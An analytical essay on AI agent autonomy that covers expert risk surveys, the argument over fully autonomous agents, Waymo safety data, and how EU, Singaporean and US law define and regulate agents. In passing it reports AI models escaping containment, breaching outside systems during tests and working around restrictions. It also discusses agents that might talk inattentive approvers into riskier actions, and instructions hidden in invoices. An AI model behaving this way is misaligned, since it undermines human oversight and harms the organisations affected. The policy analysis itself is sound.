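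Field acknowledges that sceptics may have ignored the invitation, and tried to reduce the problem by reporting results for academics, industry and safety researchers separately. This keeps one group's answers from outweighing another's, but the academics who answered may still be more interested in AI safety than those who didn't. The safety researchers are a particularly narrow sample, because most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. Their averages are all consistent with a group of only seven people, and the industry averages with a group of 14. In a group of seven, changing one person's answer from 1 to 5 would move the average by 0.57.

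Field's results nevertheless show how much the choice of panel could matter. The safety researchers strongly disagreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, while academics and industry professionals leaned slightly toward agreeing. The Delphi panelists had experience or publications in AI risk, so they were probably closer to Field's safety researchers than to the average machine-learning engineer. A panel of engineers might well have given estimates much lower than 21.5%.

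It is also unclear how well calibrated the Delphi estimates are. When well-calibrated experts give events a 20% chance, about a fifth of those events happen. Saeri and colleagues' panel had no track record of calibration, and earlier research found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the most accurate forecasters do.

Saeri and colleagues reply that their results are consistent with estimates from forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. That is a loose standard, since 2% is within an order of magnitude of 20%. Some forecasting tournaments produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but Saeri and colleagues point out that these figures aren't directly comparable because the tournaments defined catastrophe much more strictly, for example as 800 million deaths.

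The answers also depend on the wording of the questions. Saeri and colleagues described "pragmatic mitigations" in a single sentence, so one expert might have imagined voluntary testing and another strict laws. They kept the description short because they feared that a more specific one, such as a share of GDP, would pull everyone's answers toward a number that few could interpret. The fall from 21.5% to 12% therefore doesn't measure how well any particular policy would work.

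An AI system also wrote the comment summaries that the panel read between rounds. A summary can give one argument more prominence than it deserves. However, the experts could also read the original comments, and at least one quoted a summary to dispute it.

The wording of Field's statements could have influenced the answers. The claim that we can "always just turn off" a dangerous system is easy to reject, because a single exception refutes it. Field included statements favourable and unfavourable to AI safety to avoid leading people, but that doesn't make each statement neutral.

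The panel's opinions may also have changed since it gave its last ratings, eight months before Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) covered the Delphi results that July. A week before the article, news broke that an OpenAI model had broken out of containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Saeri and colleagues suggest repeating the survey to see how expert judgement changes along with the technology.

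Neither study asked what an AI agent is. Someone who calls Claude Code an agent could still agree with Field's statement that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, if they think users will supply all the goals. To measure agreement about the word itself, researchers would have to give a panel the same descriptions of a thermostat, a chatbot and a coding agent and ask which are agents and why.

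## Whether fully autonomous agents should be built

Experts who agree about the dangers of AI agents can still disagree about how much to let them do alone. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that developers should always leave people some control. Others think that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent for each job, and that even full autonomy may sometimes be justified.

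### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". Their argument has roughly this form:

1. Agents differ in how much of a program's behaviour the model controls.
2. People lose whatever control the model gains.
3. The less control people have, the greater the risks to them.
4. Full autonomy has many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit.
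5. Developers should therefore not build fully autonomous agents.

Suppose a supplier emails a company a €4,800 invoice for office chairs, and the company uses a language model to deal with it. The table applies the paper's five levels to this example.

| Level | What the model controls | What it might do with the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Summarise the invoice for a clerk |
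| Router | Which fixed path the program takes | Send the invoice to "pay" or "query" |
| Tool call | Which tool runs, and with what inputs | Select the bank-transfer tool and fill in the amount |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | Check the order, email the supplier about a mistake, then pay |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code that it writes and runs | Write a program that pays by a route nobody set up |

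On this scale, people lose control at each level by definition, since the model takes over a decision that a programmer or user would otherwise make. The claim about risk needs more support. Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from sources such as product pages, industry surveys and news articles. They drew 14 values from these, including safety, privacy and efficiency, and judged how more autonomy would affect each.

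"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" concludes that risk rises with autonomy for nine of the 14 values it considers, such as accuracy, because mistakes can compound over a long task. For the other five (assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability), it says autonomy could help as well as harm. For example, an accurate agent saves more time the more it does alone, but if the agent is inaccurate, people may have to trace a long chain of errors.

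The discussion of security in "Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" gives the best reason to draw the line at the top level of autonomy. At the four lower levels, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent at the top level can write new code, so it could open a route that the developers never thought to block.

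Mitchell and colleagues note that some researchers hope full autonomy will help them understand human intelligence. Others expect that artificial general intelligence, which might be fully autonomous, could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that even such a system should stay under some human control. Their appendix does list benefits at the highest level of autonomy, including the complete automation of complex processes, so by "no clear benefit" they presumably mean that none clearly outweighs the risks.

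These ratings are judgements rather than measurements of harm at each level. Two of them also differ between the paper's main text and its appendix. The main text lists equity among the values with mixed effects and human-likeness among those where risk rises, while the appendix reverses the two.

The definition of full autonomy is a bigger problem. The paper's table of levels describes the top level only as a model that creates and runs new code. Claude Code does that whenever it writes and tests a program, so according to the table it is already fully autonomous. Under the stricter definition it isn't, as long as its permissions hold.

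Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm from 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. The incident is a good argument for keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons. But the warning computers didn't choose tools or write code, so they would rank near the bottom of the five levels, and they were dangerous because of the decision that depended on their output.

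### Autonomy as a design choice

Kevin Feng and two colleagues at the University of Washington argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. Claude Code's manual mode, for example, gives a capable agent little autonomy. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can have a lot of autonomy if it does sums all day without supervision.

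Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. In the table, the same agent handles the same invoice at every level, and only the clerk's role changes.

| Level | User's role | How the company pays the invoice | Who decides to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The clerk does the job and asks the agent for help, such as finding the original order | The clerk |
| L2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the clerk can take over the agent's part at any time | Whoever took on that step |
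| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks for the clerk's views, such as whether to pay early for a discount | The agent, with the clerk's advice |
| L4 | Approver | The agent does everything else, then asks for a yes or no before it sends the money | The clerk, by accepting or refusing |
| L5 | Observer | The agent pays, and the clerk can only read its log or shut it down | The agent |

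The OECD's scale concerns who decides on each action. PPC Land describes the four levels in the 2026 review, which already appeared in a classification framework from the OECD (2021):

- **No action autonomy** (human support): the system recommends paying, and the clerk decides whether to do it.
- **Low** (human in the loop): the system proposes the payment and sends it only if the clerk approves.
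- **Medium** (human on the loop): the system pays unless the clerk steps in to stop it.
- **High** (human out of the loop): the system pays without human involvement.

The two scales can rank the same product very differently. An agent that does all the work but needs approval to pay is at L4, the second-highest of the five levels based on user roles. On the OECD's scale, its autonomy over the payment is low because a person has to authorise it. An agent that will pay at five o'clock unless a clerk objects has medium autonomy on the OECD's scale but doesn't clearly fit any of the five user roles.

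A system's level of autonomy can also depend on how people use it. In a worked example, the OECD (2022) rated credit scoring as having medium autonomy. A score is not itself a loan decision, so this rating makes sense only if the bank normally follows the score unless an employee intervenes.

These scales show a gap in the case against full autonomy, because how much of a program a model controls is a poor guide to how much control people have over their money. A router, which Mitchell and colleagues place only one level above the bottom, could pass a forged invoice to an automatic payment system without anyone seeing it. But an agent that writes its own code couldn't pay that invoice if it worked in a sealed-off copy of the company's systems and a clerk had to release every payment.

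A developer can set an agent's level of autonomy only if the agent can't get around the restrictions. Mitchell and colleagues worry that an agent might create a process that overrides a safeguard, and in some of the 2026 incidents Claude models worked around restrictions. As agents get better at getting around restrictions, their autonomy becomes harder to separate from their capability.

Feng and colleagues also have trouble separating an agent's autonomy from its competence when they propose a way to measure autonomy. They want an outside body to certify the highest level at which an agent will operate. In their suggested test, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and a user then gives it more and more help until it reaches a required success rate. An agent that succeeds alone counts as L5. But an incompetent agent that paid invoices without asking anyone could get a low level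 because it would need a lot of help to pass.

### What driverless cars show

If giving up control always increased harm, cars without drivers should injure more people than cars with them. On city streets, the opposite seems to be true. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, compares its cars with human drivers over 271.3 million miles through June 2026:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
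|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo raised the human rate for injury crashes because people don't report about 32% of them to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74% (1 − 0.67 / (3.77 × 0.68) ≈ 0.74).

Waymo has an obvious interest in this result, but an independent study found something similar. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, reports in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. IIHS counted only crashes that people would normally report to the police, although it had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures. The rate for crashes of all kinds was 76% lower than for human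 drivers in Phoenix but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have had serious trouble. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), three cars had entered an active construction zone, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles setting up a blockade. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no cars collided. It then restricted freeway driving in its other markets too.

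Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. In May it paused freeway trips in several cities to improve how its cars handled construction zones. In June it recalled almost its whole fleet over the same kind of fault (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November it issued two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over hand signals from police. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) says these covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles.

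Waymo had finished the update for hand signals by then but was still working on the one for closed lanes, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Federal investigators were also asking why its cars kept passing stopped school buses. Most of those violations happened after Waymo said it had installed a remedy.

The freeway incidents don't invalidate the crash figures, which cover different roads. But they show that cars with a good average crash record can still handle unusual situations badly. Thousands of cars running the same software can also share a fault, whereas one driver's misunderstanding of a lane closure doesn't cause other drivers to make the same mistake.

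Overall, the evidence contradicts the general claim that less human control means more harm. It doesn't refute the case against fully autonomous agents, because Waymo's cars don't meet the paper's definition. They work without supervision only under certain conditions, and IIHS notes that no car yet drives itself under all conditions. People also kept some control, since a regulator could order the whole fleet off the freeway even though passengers couldn't steer.

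### How far the evidence carries over to software

A driverless taxi has a narrow job on roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Crashes are easy to count, and researchers know roughly how often human drivers have them. An agent that pays invoices could meet similar conditions if it were limited to paying known suppliers, for existing orders, up to a fixed amount.

A company could then collect evidence much as Waymo did. If an agent makes *n* independent payments without a serious error, the company can be 95% confident that the agent's true rate of serious errors is below 3/*n*, because a rate of 3/*n* would produce no errors only about 5% of the time. To show that serious errors affect fewer than one payment in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 payments without one. Clerks could check each payment during this test and stop afterwards.

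An agent told to "sort out our finances" is much harder to test than a self-driving car. It might renegotiate a loan one day and write a program to move the accounts the next, so success at one job is weak evidence of success at the other. Nobody has a human error rate for such a mixture of tasks, or a unit of work comparable to a mile driven. Criminals already send forged invoices to human clerks, and they would adapt to agents, perhaps by hiding instructions in the same documents.

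Waymo's record supports letting some software agents act alone in narrow jobs after a long trial, but it offers little support for giving a general-purpose agent the same freedom.

### Why approving every step can fail

Requiring a person to approve each step an agent takes may add less safety than expected, because the person may stop checking. Suppose an agent handles 400 invoices a day, with six steps for each, and a clerk must approve every step. At ten seconds per approval, this takes the clerk 6 hours and 40 minutes a day. If two invoices are forged, a clerk who approved everything unread would still be right about the other 398. After a few weeks, many people would probably read less carefully, and the company would have a record of human approvals that involved little judgement.

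Something similar happens in cars that drive themselves only while a person watches. IIHS says that monotonous supervision can weaken drivers' attention and that many drivers trust the technology too much. The comparison isn't exact, since a driver may have to react within seconds and a clerk can take a break. But the clerk's job is harder in one respect, because a forged invoice may look exactly like a real one.

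Feng and colleagues treat this "rubber stamping" as an open problem for L4 agents. They also warn that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. But an agent that asks for approval less often has to recognise which actions matter. It might treat a change to a supplier's bank details as routine record-keeping, although the change determines where the next payment goes.

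Companies can reduce the number of approvals without removing people altogether. *The Emergence of Agentic AI*, from the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, recommends trying agents on work such as invoice matching, with clear spending limits. A clerk might then see only large payments and changes of bank details, perhaps ten a day, and have time to phone the supplier. Companies can also let software do the checking, as Claude Code's automatic mode does, although that software can make mistakes too.

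Mitchell and colleagues ask for reliable ways to override an agent and clear boundaries on what it can do. They don't require a person to approve every step, so the argument against constant approval, though strong, doesn't refute their position.

### Microsoft's position

Microsoft's policies in 2026 supported capable agents but strictly required human control. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) tracks "advanced autonomy" and "loss of control" as separate risks. A model has advanced autonomy if it can complete expert-level tasks by itself, including AI research. Loss of control means a model can undermine human control so that people can no longer reliably direct it, modify it or shut it down.

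Separating the two fits the view that a capable agent can remain under control. But the framework defines autonomy by what a model can do alone, an approach Feng and colleagues criticise in other companies' safety frameworks. They compare an agent that can earn money unaided with one that first needs a user to approve one action. A test of unaided performance would rate the first as more dangerous, even though the second is nearly as risky, since approval takes only a click.

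In September, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. Under the code, models must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. For example, an agent that followed the code would leave an invoice unpaid if it exceeded the agent's spending limit, rather than split it into two smaller payments.

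This resembles an earlier promise by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, to build "humanist" superintelligence. Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* describes such a system as controllable and subordinate to people.

Microsoft's draft accepts much of the case against full autonomy, but it wouldn't stop a company from letting an agent pay invoices unattended within set limits. It also relies on the model to follow it, unlike a payment limit that the company's bank enforces. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training when it was published, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

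### Whether the limits will hold

Mitchell and colleagues and Feng and colleagues agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both groups want developers to say how autonomous their agents are and want people to be able to stop the agents. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of L5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, with possible exceptions for tasks that human involvement would make worse and for closed environments where an agent can't affect the outside world. An agent in a closed environment is still under constraints that people set, so Mitchell and colleagues might not call it fully autonomous.

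Experts disagree about whether constraints such as a spending limit, a closed environment or an off-switch will hold against a capable agent when nobody checks its individual actions. If these constraints work reliably, developers can decide how much to automate within them by weighing benefits and drawbacks. If agents can get past them, a company that hands over control may be unable to take it back. Events in 2026, including an OpenAI model's breach of Hugging Face, gave some support to those who doubt the constraints will hold. One escape doesn't show that every form of containment will fail, but it does mean that developers can't assume theirs will work without testing it against the agents they plan to contain.

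## What the disagreement means for law and regulation

Whether a law about AI agents covers a particular system can depend on a single clause in its definition. Suppose a country required companies that use "agentic AI" to keep a record of everything the system does. If lawmakers used the European Data Protection Supervisor's definition, which requires several coordinated agents, a company with one coding agent would not have to keep the record. It would have to if it divided the same work among three copies of the model, even though the danger to its customers might be the same. New Zealand's definition would cover both versions because it requires only that a system design its own workflow and use tools.

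*Mind the Gap* found no widely adopted, binding definition of agentic AI in any major treaty, statute or regulation. Regulators rely instead on laws about AI in general and on voluntary guidance.

### Eleven definitions and their errors

*Mind the Gap* compares eleven texts with technical documentation from six developers: Anthropic, Google Cloud, OpenAI, Microsoft, C3.ai and Meta. Only one of the eleven, the European Union's AI Act of 2024, is binding law. Eight are principles, guidance or reports from public bodies. The other two are a press release from the Bank of Singapore and an academic working paper.

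The paper's abstract lists three errors in these texts: confusing what a model can do with the software that lets it act, describing text prediction as deliberation, and treating autonomy as a matter of degree, although an agent's loop makes it different in kind from a model that answers once. The body of the paper adds a fourth: describing stored text as learning or memory.

A model's capability is a poor guide to whether it can act. The G7, a group of large industrial democracies, aimed its principles at "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems". But an older model running in a loop can delete records if somebody gives it write access to a database, while a very advanced model that only writes text can't.

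The point about learning is less convincing. An agent's model usually stays fixed after training, and the scaffold only puts old text back into its input, so *Mind the Gap* warns that a law might demand a new certificate for a system that hasn't changed. But if a coding agent's stored notes now include "deploy without asking", it may behave quite differently from last week, and a regulator could have good reason to look at it again.

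The paper mainly recommends regulating the mechanisms that control what an agent can do, such as its tool permissions, its standing instructions and the barriers between it and other systems. It proposes defining an agentic AI system (slightly shortened here) as one that autonomously pursues defined goals by perceiving context, planning and carrying out multi-step actions, through access to tools, external systems and other agents. The system does this with minimal human intervention once it has its objectives, while adapting to human feedback and "operating within prescribed instructions and guardrails".

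This definition repeats some of the errors. "Perceiving" and "planning" are borrowed from descriptions of human thought, and "minimal" intervention is a matter of degree. A coding agent in manual mode might not qualify, although it runs the same loop as in automatic mode. The last clause is the most awkward because, read literally, it excludes an agent that has broken through its guardrails, which is the kind a regulator most needs to reach.

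### What the EU AI Act says

*Mind the Gap* is right that the AI Act doesn't define agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* agrees that the term has no legal definition, but holds that agents are covered by two broader categories, general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 3* shows that the Act defines an AI system in nearly the OECD's words, as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence an environment.

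Others read the Act the same way. *Double Agents* (Browne, Capel and colleagues, 2026), written by a working group of data protection officers, concluded that agents meet every requirement for an AI system. *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported similar comments from the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen.

The Act's general definition of AI systems also describes them as operating with "varying levels of autonomy", which makes the definition broad enough to cover systems with little autonomy and systems with a lot. *Mind the Gap* treats this phrase as a misunderstanding of how the systems work, but the phrase doesn't deny that a loop makes an important difference. Adding a loop changes what kind of system it is, and a user can still give that system more or less freedom.

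*Mind the Gap* is least reliable on responsibility. It describes the "provider" as the creator of the underlying model and the "deployer" as whoever uses it, and argues that the Act has no clear place for a business that takes a freely available model, adds a loop and connects it to a customer database. But the Act, as quoted by Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, also treats anyone who develops an AI *system* and puts it into service under their own name as a provider. So the business would seem to be the provider of its new system, even though another company made the model.

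The Act has a further rule for high-risk systems, which it regulates more strictly. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it rebrands or substantially modifies one, or if it changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. What this means in practice is still somewhat uncertain. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a June 2026 report from the think tank CERRE, notes that the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the chain of suppliers.

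### Singapore's two frameworks

Singapore is a better test of the claim that loose vocabulary leads to bad rules. *Mind the Gap* criticises the country's general AI framework from 2020 but doesn't discuss its separate framework for agents, which MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) had announced two months earlier. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* found no other formal framework for agentic AI.

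The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), states that there is "no consensus on what defines an AI agent". It lists common features instead. Agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, toward a goal that a user sets. One agent is enough to make a system agentic.

IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, also distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", the range of things its tools and permissions let it do. An agent that is completely free to plan but can only read files can't delete a customer's records.

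For riskier actions, the framework recommends blocking a tool in the software rather than telling the agent not to use it. This is very close to what *Mind the Gap* calls for, although IMDA only added its overview of these controls in May 2026, after the paper had appeared. Yet the framework calls the model the agent's "brain" and describes it as reasoning, so regulators can evidently describe agents in mental terms and still write sensible advice about permissions.

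### One coding agent under twelve definitions

Suppose a software company buys Claude Code and an engineer asks it to clear out old test data. The agent deletes real customer records. The table below applies the definitions quoted in *Mind the Gap*, plus Singapore's newer one, to this agent.

| Text | Does it cover the agent? | Deciding words or condition |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, as an AI system | Infers how to generate outputs that can influence virtual environments |
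| OECD definition, on which the G7 builds | Yes, as an AI system | Almost the same |
| Risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency | Yes, as an AI system | Decisions "influencing real or virtual environments" |
| ICO (Britain) | Yes, as agentic AI | Combines a language model with tools |
| New Zealand's business ministry | Yes, as agentic AI | "Designing its workflow and using available tools" |
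| Singapore, 2026 | Yes, as an agent and as agentic AI | Acts over several steps toward a user's goal |
| Singapore, 2020 | Yes, but only as AI | The strictest category requires that no human can override it |
| Maas and Olasunkanmi (working paper) | Yes, as an AI agent | Takes instructions in natural language, then acts autonomously |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | As an AI agent, but not as agentic AI | Coordination of several agents |
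| European Commission report, 2025 | No | "A multi-agent system" |
| New South Wales government | Doubtful | "Adapts continuously through learning" |
| Bank of Singapore | Doubtful | Can "independently start tasks" |

Definitions that don't mention agents give the clearest answers, while texts that list impressive features, such as continuous learning, leave doubt because a useful coding agent may lack those features.

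A broad definition of AI also has limits. A simple thermostat, which many versions of the functional view count as an agent, probably falls outside the AI Act because it follows a fixed rule and infers nothing. No one can be certain, because the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) warn against applying the definition mechanically and leave its final interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

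Even if the Act covers an agent, that may have little effect. The European Commission lists the rules that matter most for agents. The Act bans harmful manipulation, and since August 2026 it has required transparency from systems that talk to people or generate content. Rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, but most of them wouldn't apply to an ordinary coding tool. Makers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, and a model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether the Commission puts it in that category. It isn't clear that an agent would break any of these rules by deleting the customer table.

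The definitions also determine who supervises the product. 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains that, for the transparency rules and the bans, the AI Office oversees systems that come from the same company as the underlying model. Anthropic's Claude Code is one of these. If a start-up built an almost identical agent on the same model, a national authority would normally oversee it.

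### Who pays for the deleted table

The AI Act sets duties and fines, but the customers whose records are gone would normally have to rely on other law for compensation. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, argue that the obvious candidates give only partial guidance.

The law of principal and agent deals with people who act for others, and it often makes an employer answer for what an employee does at work. Unlike a human agent, software can't owe duties or be sued. Tang and Saadé warn readers not to confuse the legal and technical meanings of "agent". Calling a program an agent in the technical sense doesn't give it authority to bind anyone to a contract.

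Product liability would focus on Anthropic. The customers would have to show a defect, and Anthropic could reply that the company chose to give the agent write access to live data. Contract law could settle the dispute between Anthropic and the company if their terms cover it, but the customers never signed those terms.

In the Delphi study of AI risks, 272 experts put most responsibility on general-purpose developers and governance bodies. A court couldn't simply adopt their view, because the ratings cover whole categories of risk and the court would be considering one deletion. But the experts also considered the ability to prevent harm, which is relevant to liability. Anthropic could have made the agent ask before deleting a table, the company could have given the agent a copy of the data, and the engineer could have named the records to delete.

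Singapore's IMDA, by contrast, holds that organisations that deploy agents, and the people in them, remain accountable for what the agents do. It advises these organisations to specify in their contracts what each supplier must provide. Holding the deploying company accountable gives injured customers someone to approach, since they know the company but may never have heard of the model's developer. It could also make a small company answer for a fault that only the developer could have found.

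Records of an agent's permissions could help here. IMDA describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent that the Chinese company Tencent built and uses itself. It can read files freely but needs approval to change them, and that approval lasts for one session. Approval for a command can last permanently within a project, though a suspicious variation triggers a new request. A record of these approvals would show whether somebody had allowed the deletion, but not that they had understood it. IMDA suggests tracking how long people take to respond and how often they refuse, to detect rubber-stamping.

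### Four ways to write the rule

Lawmakers who want a single legal definition of an agent can adopt one before specialists agree. A traffic law can include or exclude bicycles without settling what a vehicle is. With a definition, companies would know in advance whether the law applies to them, and lawmakers could impose duties that make sense only for agents, such as keeping a record of every action. For this reason, *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, following Bent, treats definition as the foundation of good governance.

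The disagreement would resurface, though, in lawsuits over what words like "planning" mean. Companies could also redesign products to fall just outside the legal definition. The more features the definition required, the easier that would be, and the sooner a new kind of system would fall outside it.

**Thresholds** replace the question "is it an agent?" with a measurement. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the AI Act's systemic-risk category includes general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. People who disagree about what agency is can still agree on whether a model exceeds that number. But the amount of training is a poor guide to the permissions a customer later gives an agent. A threshold for autonomy would track the danger more closely, but experts' scales of autonomy conflict, and a user can change an agent's autonomy with one setting. The EU doesn't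 rely entirely on the training threshold, since the Commission can designate further models on other grounds.

The experts' dispute matters least under **rules tied to use and harm**. A recruitment tool can harm applicants whether it ranks them in one step or spends a week researching them. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't remove a system's high-risk status, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. A company therefore couldn't avoid the rules by having a manager approve each decision. At a session covered in Digital Watch's *Agentic AI in Focus Opportunities Risks and Governance* (2026), Ellie Sakhaee of Google argued for regulating applications of agents rather than the underlying models.

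Rules about use work less well for an agent that can do almost anything. If an engineer asked Claude Code to sort job applications, that request would turn a coding tool into a recruitment tool. Article 25 might then make the engineer's employer the provider of a high-risk system, with duties it didn't know about. Rules about use are also poorly suited to harm that happens before a product has any users, as in the break-ins during security tests.

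The remaining option is to **avoid the word "agent"** and rely on laws about data protection, computer misuse, product safety or AI in general. The EU has mostly done this so far. Such laws are hard to evade by redesigning a product, and they don't go out of date when engineers change their terminology. But a law that treats a coding agent like a spam filter can't set special requirements for the coding agent. Older laws may also depend on what a person intended or knew. If a statute punishes only intentional access to someone else's computer, prosecutors may struggle to apply it to a break-in that no human intended.

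If experts keep disagreeing, the case for a single legal definition of an AI agent weakens most. The best alternative may be a rule based on permissions. A law could require a log and a way to undo changes for any AI system that can alter or delete other people's data without a human approving each change. It would cover Claude Code in automatic mode but not a thermostat or a plain chatbot, and nobody would need to decide which of them are agents. It would also cover some simple systems that few people worry about, so lawmakers would still need to exempt trivial cases.

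### What European policy experts thought

Experts on AI policy may not consider definitions the main problem. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, held a policy Delphi, a variant of the Delphi method that aims more to map disagreement than to produce consensus. They invited 203 people in April 2024, and 29 took part in at least one of two rounds. Most were academics, policymakers or staff of think tanks and other non-governmental organisations. Only two people from industry answered the first round and one the second.

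The study also departed from the usual Delphi procedure by letting new experts join in the second round and showing the panel only general findings from the first. The results therefore can't show whether anyone changed their mind after reading the others' reasons.

In the second round, 18 experts rated what would keep European AI regulation useful as the technology changes:

| Factor | Rated somewhat or very important | Total score (maximum 90) |
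|---|---|---|
| Enough resources for enforcement | 84% | 80 |
| Updating the rules through secondary legislation | 78% | 71 |
| A technology-neutral definition of AI systems | 61% | 65 |
| A risk-based approach | 61% | 65 |
| Standards developed with industry | 55% | 64 |
| Regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new products) | 50% | 61 |

Ojanen and colleagues conclude that lasting regulation depends more on enforcement than on the law's scope or technical details. One panelist thought that a technology-neutral definition of AI "may be a red herring". Another pointed out that courts can interpret a law flexibly according to its purpose.

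The ranking is plausible but rests on very few people. Enforcement came ahead of the definition by 15 experts to 11. The question also wasn't about agents, which were much less common in mid-2024. And enforcement and scope aren't really alternatives, because even a well-funded regulator can't act against a system that the law doesn't cover.

The experts mainly worried that the policies they wanted were unlikely to happen. For example, 86% considered strong global governance of AI by the end of the decade desirable, but only 28% thought it likely. And 81% expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, which 86% considered undesirable.

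They also disagreed about the AI Act. One called its definitions "too broad and ambiguous", while others thought the breadth made them flexible. Only about a third thought the Act's risk-based approach was likely to stay appropriate as general-purpose systems improved, and 43% chose the neutral answer.

The panel leaned toward updating existing liability laws for each sector, but still saw value in a separate directive on AI liability. The Commission has since withdrawn its proposal for one. The panel was much firmer about self-regulation, with 80% disagreeing that the EU should continue to rely on it. That figure might well have been lower if the panel had included more people from industry.

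### Europe's first test

The EU is now finding out how far its law reaches. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the office was looking into the OpenAI and Anthropic models that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, says the office requested more information because it found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

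The European Commission could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December or delay them until January, according to a Bloomberg report cited on 6 December in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

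The legal dispute has little to do with whether these systems are agents. The Act exempts research, and both companies were testing their models when the models got out. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers contest whether the Act applies. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption does apply, even a perfect definition of an agent wouldn't have helped, because the exemption depends on what the company was doing at the time.

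### Standards and liability in the United States

American policy on agents has so far relied on voluntary standards. In February 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, began an initiative on agent standards. Its acting director, Austin Mayron, said at the session Digital Watch covered that the centre had asked companies about agent security and planned to ask people in health care, education and finance what kept them from using agents. NIST, which works alongside the centre, had published a draft on identity and verification for AI.

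Standards like these can help even if nobody agrees on a definition. A method for proving which company's software sent a payment request is useful whether that software is an agent or a simple script. The speakers at the session preferred voluntary standards to prescriptive regulation, nearly the reverse of the European panel's view. Apart from Mayron, they mostly worked for technology and payment companies, so the contrast may reflect who was speaking as much as any difference between the continents.

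Some members of Congress want binding rules. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months.

Liability for unintended actions could avoid the argument about agency, since an injured person might not have to prove that the model was an agent. Much would then depend on what "unintended" means. The break-ins at real companies look like clear cases because nobody wanted them. The deleted customer table is harder to classify because the engineer did ask for a deletion, though of different records, and the developer could argue that the agent had only carried out a careless instruction.
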